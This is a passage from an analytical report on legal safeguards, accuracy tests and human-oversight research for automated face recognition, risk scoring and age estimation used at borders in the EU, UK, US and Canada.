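Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces from live cameras and searches for them in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Border control, migration, asylum and law enforcement are exempt from this rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies have a reason to want the exemption because the checks take staff time. At the invented post with 100 alerts a day, two separate two-minute checks of every alert would take 400 minutes, but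 the post has only one hour of staff time. False alerts create this workload, and dropping the second check would give the people wrongly flagged less protection.

### What the public can find out

*Article 27* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how often the agency will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and how complaints will work. The agency then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* that these requirements are a minimum and that national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before using it. A member state could, for example, require the agency to publish its assessment.

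Without such a national rule, an outsider may see very little. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49* puts border, migration and police systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even that entry leaves out some of the most useful information, including the description of the system's inputs and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. Providers also don't have to file instructions for using these systems, according to *Annex II*, as posted by Statewatch, a civil-liberties group. This secrecy can stop smugglers from learning how to avoid a system, but it also stops a lawyer from discovering that the same tool was used in the cases of ten clients with similar refusals.

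A traveller may be able to learn more about how a system was used in her own case. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision may demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right. It is also unclear which decisions the right covers, because the article applies to those taken "on the basis of" a system's output, while Recital 171, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An agency could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply because its officer relied mainly on the interview.

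### When these duties begin

The nurse can't use most of these protections yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 14, 26 and 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for two years and eight months after the duties begin.

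*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives AI components of the large EU databases even longer to comply, until 31 December 2030, if they enter service before 2 August 2027. *Annex X* on the same site lists these databases, which include the Entry/Exit System and the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted people and people banned from entry. The longest delay therefore applies to the systems where a single error can spread furthest, because a wrong record can follow a traveller to every border that uses the database.

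Article 86 isn't in the sections that the Omnibus postponed, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A court may have to decide whether the right has any practical effect before December 2027.

The EU is also working on a package of changes to its rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October 2026. The position includes an exception for processing sensitive data in biometric verification, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, so the existing data protection rules still apply.

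### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. A border agency would normally need the last exception. Police work comes under a separate directive with a similar rule.

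An agency could argue that the nurse's refusal was not "solely" automated, because an officer signed it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would owe her the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender had no information about how the score was calculated.

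The nurse could argue that her risk score works in the same way. The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is plausible but less certain that it applies to a score and an officer within one agency. Much would depend on evidence of how officers use the score. If they refused 98% of the people whom the software flagged and 2% of everyone else, the agency would need to show that the officers had independent grounds. Logs of how often officers depart from the score would therefore matter as much as the written rule allowing them to.

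In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the company's interests against hers. A useful explanation would tell the nurse that her score would have been low if she had booked a month earlier. She could then dispute whether late booking is relevant, which she could not do if she were told only about "risk indicators".

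In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU Court of Justice ruled on the EU's screening of air passengers by their booking data. It required a person to review each match individually before the authorities take any action that adversely affects the passenger, using clear criteria that reviewers apply consistently. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention, partly because passengers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged them, and therefore unable to challenge the result. The judgment interprets the rules on passenger data, so it doesn't ban machine learning at borders generally. It is still the clearest statement of what a human review should involve, although the Court didn't say how much time a reviewer needs.

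### The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions, as long as the person can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". This wording helps a traveller if an officer approved the decision without reviewing it, but she has to find out that this happened. A separate exemption lets the Home Office withhold personal data when disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control.

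In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for the argument DHS made about its border detection system in 2024, that an agent reviews the output first. Agencies can also waive these requirements. The memorandum governs how officials behave and doesn't give the nurse a right she could enforce in court.

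She would have to look elsewhere for a remedy. DHS runs a redress programme, DHS TRIP, for travellers whom officers repeatedly stop or wrongly match with a watchlist. DHS can correct their records but usually won't confirm whether a foreign traveller is on a list, so such a traveller may get her record corrected without learning what was wrong with it. US law also bars courts from reviewing most summary removals at the border and most visa refusals.

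Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the broadest definition of the three. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a ranking tool is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. Departments must assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels, publish the result, notify the people affected and explain decisions to them. A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, but the system may decide alone at the lower two. The Directive is weakest on enforcement, because it is government policy and a breach doesn't by itself give an applicant a claim for damages. It also tells departments to direct people to existing remedies but doesn't create a new appeal.

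### Who pays for the harm

Correcting the nurse's record won't refund her flight or make up for the missed wedding. The AI Act gives her no right to compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that someone's fault had caused a harmful output. According to Bauer, the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and plans no replacement.

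The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue a manufacturer. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

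Whether a person can claim under the Directive depends more on the kind of harm than on the kind of machine. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If a patrol robot knocks a traveller down and breaks her wrist, she can sue its maker. The refused nurse has lost money and a family occasion, which the Directive doesn't cover. If a person suffers a stroke while a call agent keeps him in the wrong queue, his injury qualifies, but he would have to show that a safe product would have recognised the emergency and that earlier help would have made a difference. His claim would be against the provider, since the emergency service only uses the product.

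Suing the agency involves different obstacles. In the EU, the nurse can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if unlawful processing of her data caused her loss or distress. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that there is no minimum level of seriousness for such harm, but she must show that she suffered some. Claims for other unlawful acts by a national authority depend largely on national law. In the UK, an unlawful decision doesn't by itself entitle a person to damages, but unlawful detention does, even if the officer acted in good faith. A traveller detained because of a false match may therefore have a better claim than one who was simply sent home. UK emergency services can also be liable. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld damages against an ambulance service for an unexplained delay after it had accepted a call.

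American claimants face several legal barriers. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for employees' negligence, but excludes policy choices and the conduct of independent contractors. Buying a tower and deciding how closely to watch it may well count as policy choices. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional damages claim against an individual Border Patrol agent. A manufacturer may be able to rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects contractors that built equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of known dangers. Many states also limit claims against 911 services. In Canada, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but courts protect core policy decisions.

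An agency can reduce these difficulties in advance with a contract that requires the vendor to keep logs, disclose faults and share the cost of claims. The injured person isn't a party to that contract and usually can't enforce it. A rule that the agency pays first and then recovers the money from the vendor would help her more, because she knows which agency refused her but may never learn whose software it used.

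Getting the decision paused is often harder than getting it reviewed. Under the Schengen Borders Code, which governs entry to most of the EU, a traveller who is refused entry receives written reasons and may appeal, but the appeal doesn't suspend the refusal. The nurse could therefore win her appeal months after the wedding. The table shows what someone in her position could demand in each place, excluding asylum claims and the special rules for police and national security.

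| Right | European Union | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | Yes if the decision is solely automated; more widely under the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes if a significant decision is solely automated | No general right | Yes, if the Directive covers the system |
| Reasons | Written reasons for a refusal of entry; an explanation of a solely automated decision | Information about a solely automated decision, with an immigration exemption | Limited; officials may withhold watchlist status | A meaningful explanation, more detailed for higher-impact systems |
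| Correction of data | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, under the UK GDPR | Through DHS TRIP, often without learning what changed | On request, under the Privacy Act |
| Human review | For solely automated decisions, and for each passenger-data match before adverse action | On request, for solely automated significant decisions | Where the agency considers it appropriate | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
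| Suspension of the decision | Not by appealing against a refusal of entry; a national court may order it | Normally only if a judge orders it | Rarely | The Federal Court may pause a removal |
| Damages | For data protection breaches; from a manufacturer for injury; otherwise mostly under national law | For data protection breaches or unlawful detention | For some negligence, with wide immunities | For negligence, but not for core policy decisions |

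## Accuracy tests of face recognition and age estimation

A traveller who disputes a face match needs to know how often the software is wrong, and so does a court deciding whether an agency was entitled to rely on it. The best-known tests come from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on millions of official photographs. An algorithm's error rate depends on the photographs, the people in them and a setting that the agency or its supplier chooses, so the tests don't produce a single figure.

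### From a score to a match

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

Face recognition developers choose their own scoring scales, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains, so a score of 90 out of 100 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. A threshold that suits one version of the software may be wrong for the next.

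Suppose 1,000 rightful travellers and 1,000 impostors use a passport gate. With the threshold at 60, the gate turns away two of the travellers and admits ten of the impostors. Raising the threshold to 70, with the same software, turns away 15 travellers and admits one impostor, so there are fewer false matches but more false non-matches. A supplier could achieve zero false matches by rejecting everyone, so either error rate means little without the other. NIST therefore sets the threshold to give a chosen false match rate and then measures how often the software fails to recognise the right person.

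An agency might choose its threshold to meet a security target, or to limit how many possible matches its staff have to review. But according to NIST, agencies often use the value their supplier recommends, which the supplier may have worked out from photographs of a different population.

### Why a search produces more false matches than a check

A passport gate makes one comparison, while a search among a million faces may make a million. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who isn't in the database will return at least one wrong person with a probability of

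**1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%**

The chance that a search returns a false match, when small, is roughly the false match rate multiplied by the number of stored faces. With one million stored faces, keeping false matches to one search in 1,000 would therefore require a false match rate of about one in a billion. The agency would have to raise the match threshold to reach that rate, and the software would then miss more of the people who are in the database.

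NIST gives an example of how the make-up of the database also affects false matches. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in ten million, and never matches a woman with a man. A woman who isn't in the database has about a 20% chance of a false match, against 0.8% for a man. If an agency searches for equal numbers of such women and men, women get 96% of the false matches even though they make up a fifth of the database.

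This arithmetic doesn't apply to every product. Some algorithms adjust each score to the rest of the database, or use an index instead of comparing every face, so their false matches may hardly increase as the database grows. An agency therefore can't rely on a verification test to predict how well a product will search.

### What the NIST tests found

The NIST test that most resembles a passport gate compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets the threshold for this test at one false match in 100,000 comparisons. In *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, the supplier Paravision says that at that rate its software failed to recognise fewer than 0.65% of people in every demographic group in June 2023. Results vary widely between suppliers. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST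 FRTE* describes an algorithm that had climbed more than 100 places by January 2026 but still ranked only 178th at comparing visa photographs with border ones.

The best algorithms also search large databases accurately. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (2023) reported that software from Idemia found the right person 99.88% of the time among 12 million police mugshots. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in the latest test on a database of that size. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that algorithms from four leading suppliers missed between 0.10% and 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a threshold that produced a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't. ID Tech doesn't link these figures to one type of photograph. The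 type matters because mugshots are taken in controlled conditions, while someone who searches from a phone in the street, as US immigration officers do with an app called Mobile Fortify, usually starts with a worse picture.

Even good software has difficulty with some faces. According to ID Tech, NIST found that algorithms fail to recognize people more often when their faces have aged since the stored photograph, and that twins and lookalikes can cause more false matches.

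### Differences by age, sex and region of birth

False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting would prevent many of these errors.

False matches are harder to prevent because they also occur with excellent photographs. Some algorithms are worse at telling apart faces within certain groups, partly because their developers trained them on too few pictures of those groups. Critics say NIST's photographs are too good to reflect real conditions. NIST replies that large differences in false matches occur even with good photographs. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the criticism for false non-matches.

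NIST illustrates these differences with one algorithm at a single threshold, comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

These differences matter most to innocent travellers checked against a watchlist. If the watchlist held 100 Nigerian women over 65, another woman from that group would have about a 75% chance of a false match at this threshold. A young Polish man checked against a list of 100 young Polish men would have a 0.6% chance. An agency would use a higher threshold for searches, but usually the same one for everyone.

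NIST also tests searches directly, using good photographs from immigration offices and a database of about 728,000 border photographs. It sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database return a false match. With one algorithm, roughly 40% of such searches for East Asian women returned a false match, about 200 times the rate for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

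An agency can protect the worst-affected group by setting the threshold to suit that group, as NIST recommends, but the software then misses more people in every group. Choosing an algorithm with smaller differences between groups avoids many of these extra misses, but the agency can't identify one from the overall ranking alone.

### Homeland Security's tests of the whole process

NIST's tests use existing photographs. At a border, the camera must first capture a usable picture of a person who may be moving, looking away or wearing a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security tests this in its Biometric Technology Rallies, in which volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. If the camera does not capture someone's face, the process fails, even though the matching software made no mistake.

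In the department's 2020 rally, the median combination of camera and software identified about 93% of volunteers without masks and 77% of those with masks. The best combinations reached nearly 100% and 96%. Paravision reports that its technology identified 100% of people in the 2021 and 2022 rallies, across gender, race and skin tone. It gives no figures for failed image capture, so readers can't tell from its claim how many volunteers the cameras missed.

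Suppose a gate's camera fails to photograph 2% of travellers and the software recognises 99.5% of the rest. The gate then recognises 97.5% of travellers. An agency that planned its staffing from the software's 0.5% error rate would have to question five times as many people as it expected.

### The UK plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages

Facial age estimation uses technology similar to face recognition, but it estimates a person's age without identifying them. Developers train the algorithm on photographs of people whose ages they know. The UK plans to use facial age estimation from 2027 on asylum seekers who say they are children but have no documents to prove it.

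Immigration officers currently make the first decision on age, often after someone has arrived in a small boat. The Home Office guide *Facial Age Estimation*, published in May 2026, says they may treat a person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person looks and behaves "significantly over 18". Otherwise they treat the person as a child and ask a local authority to investigate further. The planned software would estimate an age within seconds, but an officer would still decide. Officers wouldn't use it if they already accepted that someone was a child. The guide sets no minimum time for the decision and acknowledges that officers are often under pressure to process many arrivals quickly.

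Either mistake can be serious. According to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, a child whom officers treat as an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal. An adult whom officers treat as a child may live or study with children.

### The leaked Home Office test

The Home Office refused to release its evaluation of the technology, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy dated April 2025. The department tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits, with a smaller subset showing asylum seekers. About 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers usually question someone's age. These photographs were "routinely worse" than those taken of the same people months later.

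The leaked report focuses on the "best performing supplier" but does not make clear which company that was. Its algorithm tended to overestimate children's ages, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was over 18. The average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan African girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years.

This figure is a mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age regardless of direction. If the software estimates two 16-year-olds to be 13 and 19, its mean absolute error is three years. An overestimate of 4.6 years would make a 14-year-old girl appear to be 18.6. Errors would vary from girl to girl, and some would get higher estimates. The Home Office guide gives a margin of only about 2.5 years for the best systems between the ages of 16 and 18, which does not show how much worse the results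 are for this group. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officers questioned in 2025.

The evaluation is therefore much stronger on visa photographs than on the pictures officers would use. The evaluators suspected that trauma and hard journeys make young people look older, but couldn't tell how much of the error came from this rather than from poor photographs. The distinction hardly matters for a child at the border, because both problems are likely to occur together.

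### What the NIST data show about Cognitec

Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that the Home Office awarded a £322,000 contract to Cognitec, a face recognition company in Dresden, in May 2026. Cognitec had submitted an algorithm to NIST in April. Lighthouse Reports extracted the data behind NIST's online charts and calculated how many 16-year-olds the algorithm estimated to be 18 or over.

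The software classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults. Immigration officers took these photographs with webcams, and NIST's *cognitec 001* (2026) says that many show faces at an angle or in poor light. On better photographs from immigration offices, the figure was still more than a third. Across NIST's datasets, the software classed more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Results by sex were less consistent, with boys faring worse on the border photographs and girls on the better ones.

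Choosing another supplier probably wouldn't solve the problem. Cognitec (2025) claimed the best average ranking in NIST's tests across both sexes and six regions, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* placed Cognitec's newer algorithm among the top five on some measures in May 2026. Since 2014 the lowest average error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1, but an error of three years matters much more at 17 than at 40.

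Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it wasn't allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It said that all the algorithms in NIST's test show demographic bias, often because of image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with algorithms of similar accuracy. This may be true, but being less biased than other products doesn't help a child whom officers wrongly treat as an adult. Cognitec also said it is trying to reduce the bias with more diverse training data and other changes.

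### Raising the challenge age

In the figures for Cognitec, anyone with an estimated age of 18 or more counts as an adult. An agency can allow for error by setting a higher cut-off, called a challenge age. The software then passes fewer children as adults but challenges more adults. Shops often use 25, so a customer who appears younger has to prove that he or she is over 18. An adult can do this at a shop with a driving licence, but an asylum seeker without documents can't, so a higher challenge age means that more adults enter accommodation and services meant for children.

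Lighthouse Reports found that raising Cognitec's challenge age reduced the number of children classed as adults but widened the relative gap between regions. At a challenge age of 18, a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classed as an adult. At 24, the West African child was more than ten times as likely. The invented figures below, for 1,000 children from each region, show how both can happen.

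| Challenge age | West African children classed as adults | East European children classed as adults | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 500 | 220 | 280 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 12 |

With a challenge age of 24, a 16-year-old whom the software takes for 19 is not classed as an adult. That happens only if the software overestimates the 16-year-old's age by at least eight years, and such large errors are concentrated in the group for which it performs worst. In this example, both groups are much better off with the higher challenge age, so the larger ratio between their error rates is a poor reason to keep it at 18. The ratio still matters because nearly all the remaining mistakes would affect West African children.

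The Home Office guide says the software can allow a margin similar to the one officers already apply, but gives no number. Until the department chooses one, nobody can calculate how many children its system would misclassify. The Lighthouse figures at 18 show what would happen with no margin, which is probably harsher than the eventual rule.

### How this compares with officers' own judgement

Officers also make many mistakes without the software. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 17% of people whom officials first judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that supports refugees, found that officials wrongly treated 755 children as adults during 2025, Biometric Update reports.

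The 17% is the share of decisions to class someone as an adult that were wrong, so it is not comparable with the two thirds of 16-year-olds that Cognitec's software misclassified. Suppose that 100 children aged 16 and 400 adults have their ages questioned. If software classed 67 of the children and all the adults as adults, 67 of its 467 adult decisions would be wrong, or 14%. By that measure it would seem better than the officers, despite misjudging two thirds of the children. The official figure of 17% may also be too low, because some children never get a second assessment.

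The leaked evaluation and the NIST tests measure the algorithm alone, but the Home Office proposes to combine it with an officer. A fair comparison would have officers judge the same young people with and without the software, then check both sets of decisions against reliable evidence of age.

The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that doesn't replace or overrule human judgement, and that officers will treat people as children in uncertain cases. It has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the tests and trials independently. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch replied that officers may trust the computer over their own judgement. The software could also weaken the rule that two officers must decide independently, because the same wrong estimate, such as 22 for a 16-year-old, could influence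 both of them.

Independent scientists have had little opportunity to examine the plan. The Home Office disbanded its scientific committee on age assessment days before announcing the plan, and two former members said that nobody had consulted them. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspects that the department wanted to avoid criticism. In an open letter, Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations asked for the impact assessments and test results, including results for young people whose faces have aged through trauma. They also asked how someone could contest an estimate, which the Home Office guide does not explain.

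## Experiments on people who check machine decisions

The Home Office expects an officer to notice when age-estimation software is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people correct a machine's mistakes, mostly using pairs of faces, because the experimenter knows whether two photographs show the same person.

### How well people match faces

Passport officers make many mistakes even without software. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney passport office. As each student walked up, the officer's laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it matched. Officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

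In some ways this was easier than border work, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a small group of students, whereas a smuggler can look for a passport whose owner resembles the client. When the researchers returned two years later with older photographs, 27 officers took much longer than 38 students but did no better overall. The two groups recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person.

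Officers with decades of experience were no more accurate than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from the work because they rarely find out whether they were right. Accuracy still varied widely between individuals, from officers who made no mistakes to some who scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

Checking the results of a database search is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) tested passport officers who use face recognition software every day and check an average of 60 lists of possible matches. They made a mistake on about half the lists in the test and did no better than untrained students. An agency that relies on the software's benchmark score would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy of the whole process.

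### How a displayed answer changes a judgement

At a border, the person checking a match usually sees the software's answer first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so half the labels were wrong.

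Volunteers mistook two strangers for the same person 25% of the time when the label read "same", 17% when it read "different" and 19% when there was no label. When a pair did show the same person, they recognised this 72% of the time with a "same" label and 66% with a "different" one.

The researchers wanted to know whether the labels distracted people from the faces or changed how much similarity they required. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. It assumes that a viewer, like face recognition software, answers "same" when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Two measures follow from the viewers' rates of hits, meaning same-person pairs that they recognise, and of false matches:

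**sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false matches)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false matches)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference within the margin of error. The threshold was clearly higher with the "different" label, at 0.27 compared with 0.05. So people could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label, but they needed less similarity to answer "same" when the label was "same". Telling officers to look more carefully may therefore not remove the bias.

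Labels from a human shifted judgements just as much as labels from a computer, even though more of the volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. This suggests that a second officer who can see the first officer's answer adds less protection than an agency might hope. The influence also grows as the task gets harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked.

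Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, designed a task to resemble monitoring passport gates. Three groups of 30 students each judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 showed impostors. For the first two groups, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". The third group saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs, and at first was also told after each answer whether it was correct. The table shows how much less accurate students were when a label was wrong than when it was right.

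| Group | Fall in accuracy on same-person pairs | Fall in accuracy on impostor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Told to check the labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Told to check the labels, after a long run without errors | 25 points | 39 points |

In the second group, students caught only 48% of the impostors whom the label had wrongly cleared, about as many as they would have caught by tossing a coin. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student in the third group saw only one such impostor. Still, this group did significantly worse on wrong labels overall than the students who had tried to ignore the labels. Officers also see a long run of correct answers when a gate works well.

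### Long watches and rare impostors

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described goes back to experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In 1948 he had British servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Fysh and Bindemann cite face-matching experiments in which people similarly became considerably worse at detecting impostors over a single long session, and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* also describes a progressive decline.

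People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed about 25% of impostors when half of the face pairs showed impostors, and nearly 50% when only 10% did, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Real impostors are probably much rarer. *You shall not pass*, a 2020 study of fake identity cards, estimates that fewer than 1% of passengers present one and concludes that laboratory experiments probably underestimate real error rates.

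Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) compared security professionals with other adults in three experiments and found the same pattern in both groups. The first experiment could have missed a modest benefit because it had only 24 professionals, divided among nine conditions, but the later two gave the same result.

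The reason people miss rare targets depends on the task. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that screeners look at fewer of the objects in each X-rayed bag when few bags contain a weapon. Someone watching camera feeds from a border tower may well do the same. In face matching, Weatherford and colleagues say that studies have found no sign of people stopping early. Instead, people learn to expect genuine documents and require less similarity between the face and the photo before accepting one. Giving them more time therefore doesn't help much.

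Both problems get worse as the software improves. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and the gates stop 90% of impostors, about one in 10,000 admitted travellers is an impostor. If the gates stop 99%, about one in 100,000 is. Fewer impostors get through, but the officer at the monitoring screen may go for weeks without one and has good reason to trust the gates by the time one gets through. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people's trust in face recognition software rose after a single session of using it.

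### Officials, risk scores and selective deference

A visa ranking or a risk score is harder to check than a face match because a checker can't compare photographs to see whether it is right. Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use risk scores in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Online workers in the United States read short descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be rearrested or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Those who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate they or the score had been. The score also led people to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

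Green and Chen's later experiment, with 2,140 people, suggests that a score can also change what people care about. Participants who saw the risk scores gave risk more weight in their decisions. This widened the racial gap in pretrial detention by 1.9% and, in a second task on government home loans, reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. An officer who sees a score for the risk of overstaying might likewise give less weight to the applicant's reasons for travelling.

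*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so there was no general automation bias. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect it had made officials more careful.

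Selective deference is therefore a plausible danger at a border, but the evidence for it among officials is weak. If it occurs, overall override rates could hide it, because an officer might overrule half of all warnings and still accept nearly every warning about one nationality. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names, so the awareness that Article 14 requires would not cover selective deference.

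The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice from software when making hiring or lending decisions (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They followed discriminatory advice as often as advice from a system designed to be fair. Inexperience can't explain this, since the participants had relevant experience. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices but didn't eliminate it, because they had biases of their own. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness. The report concludes that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

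### Which remedies worked

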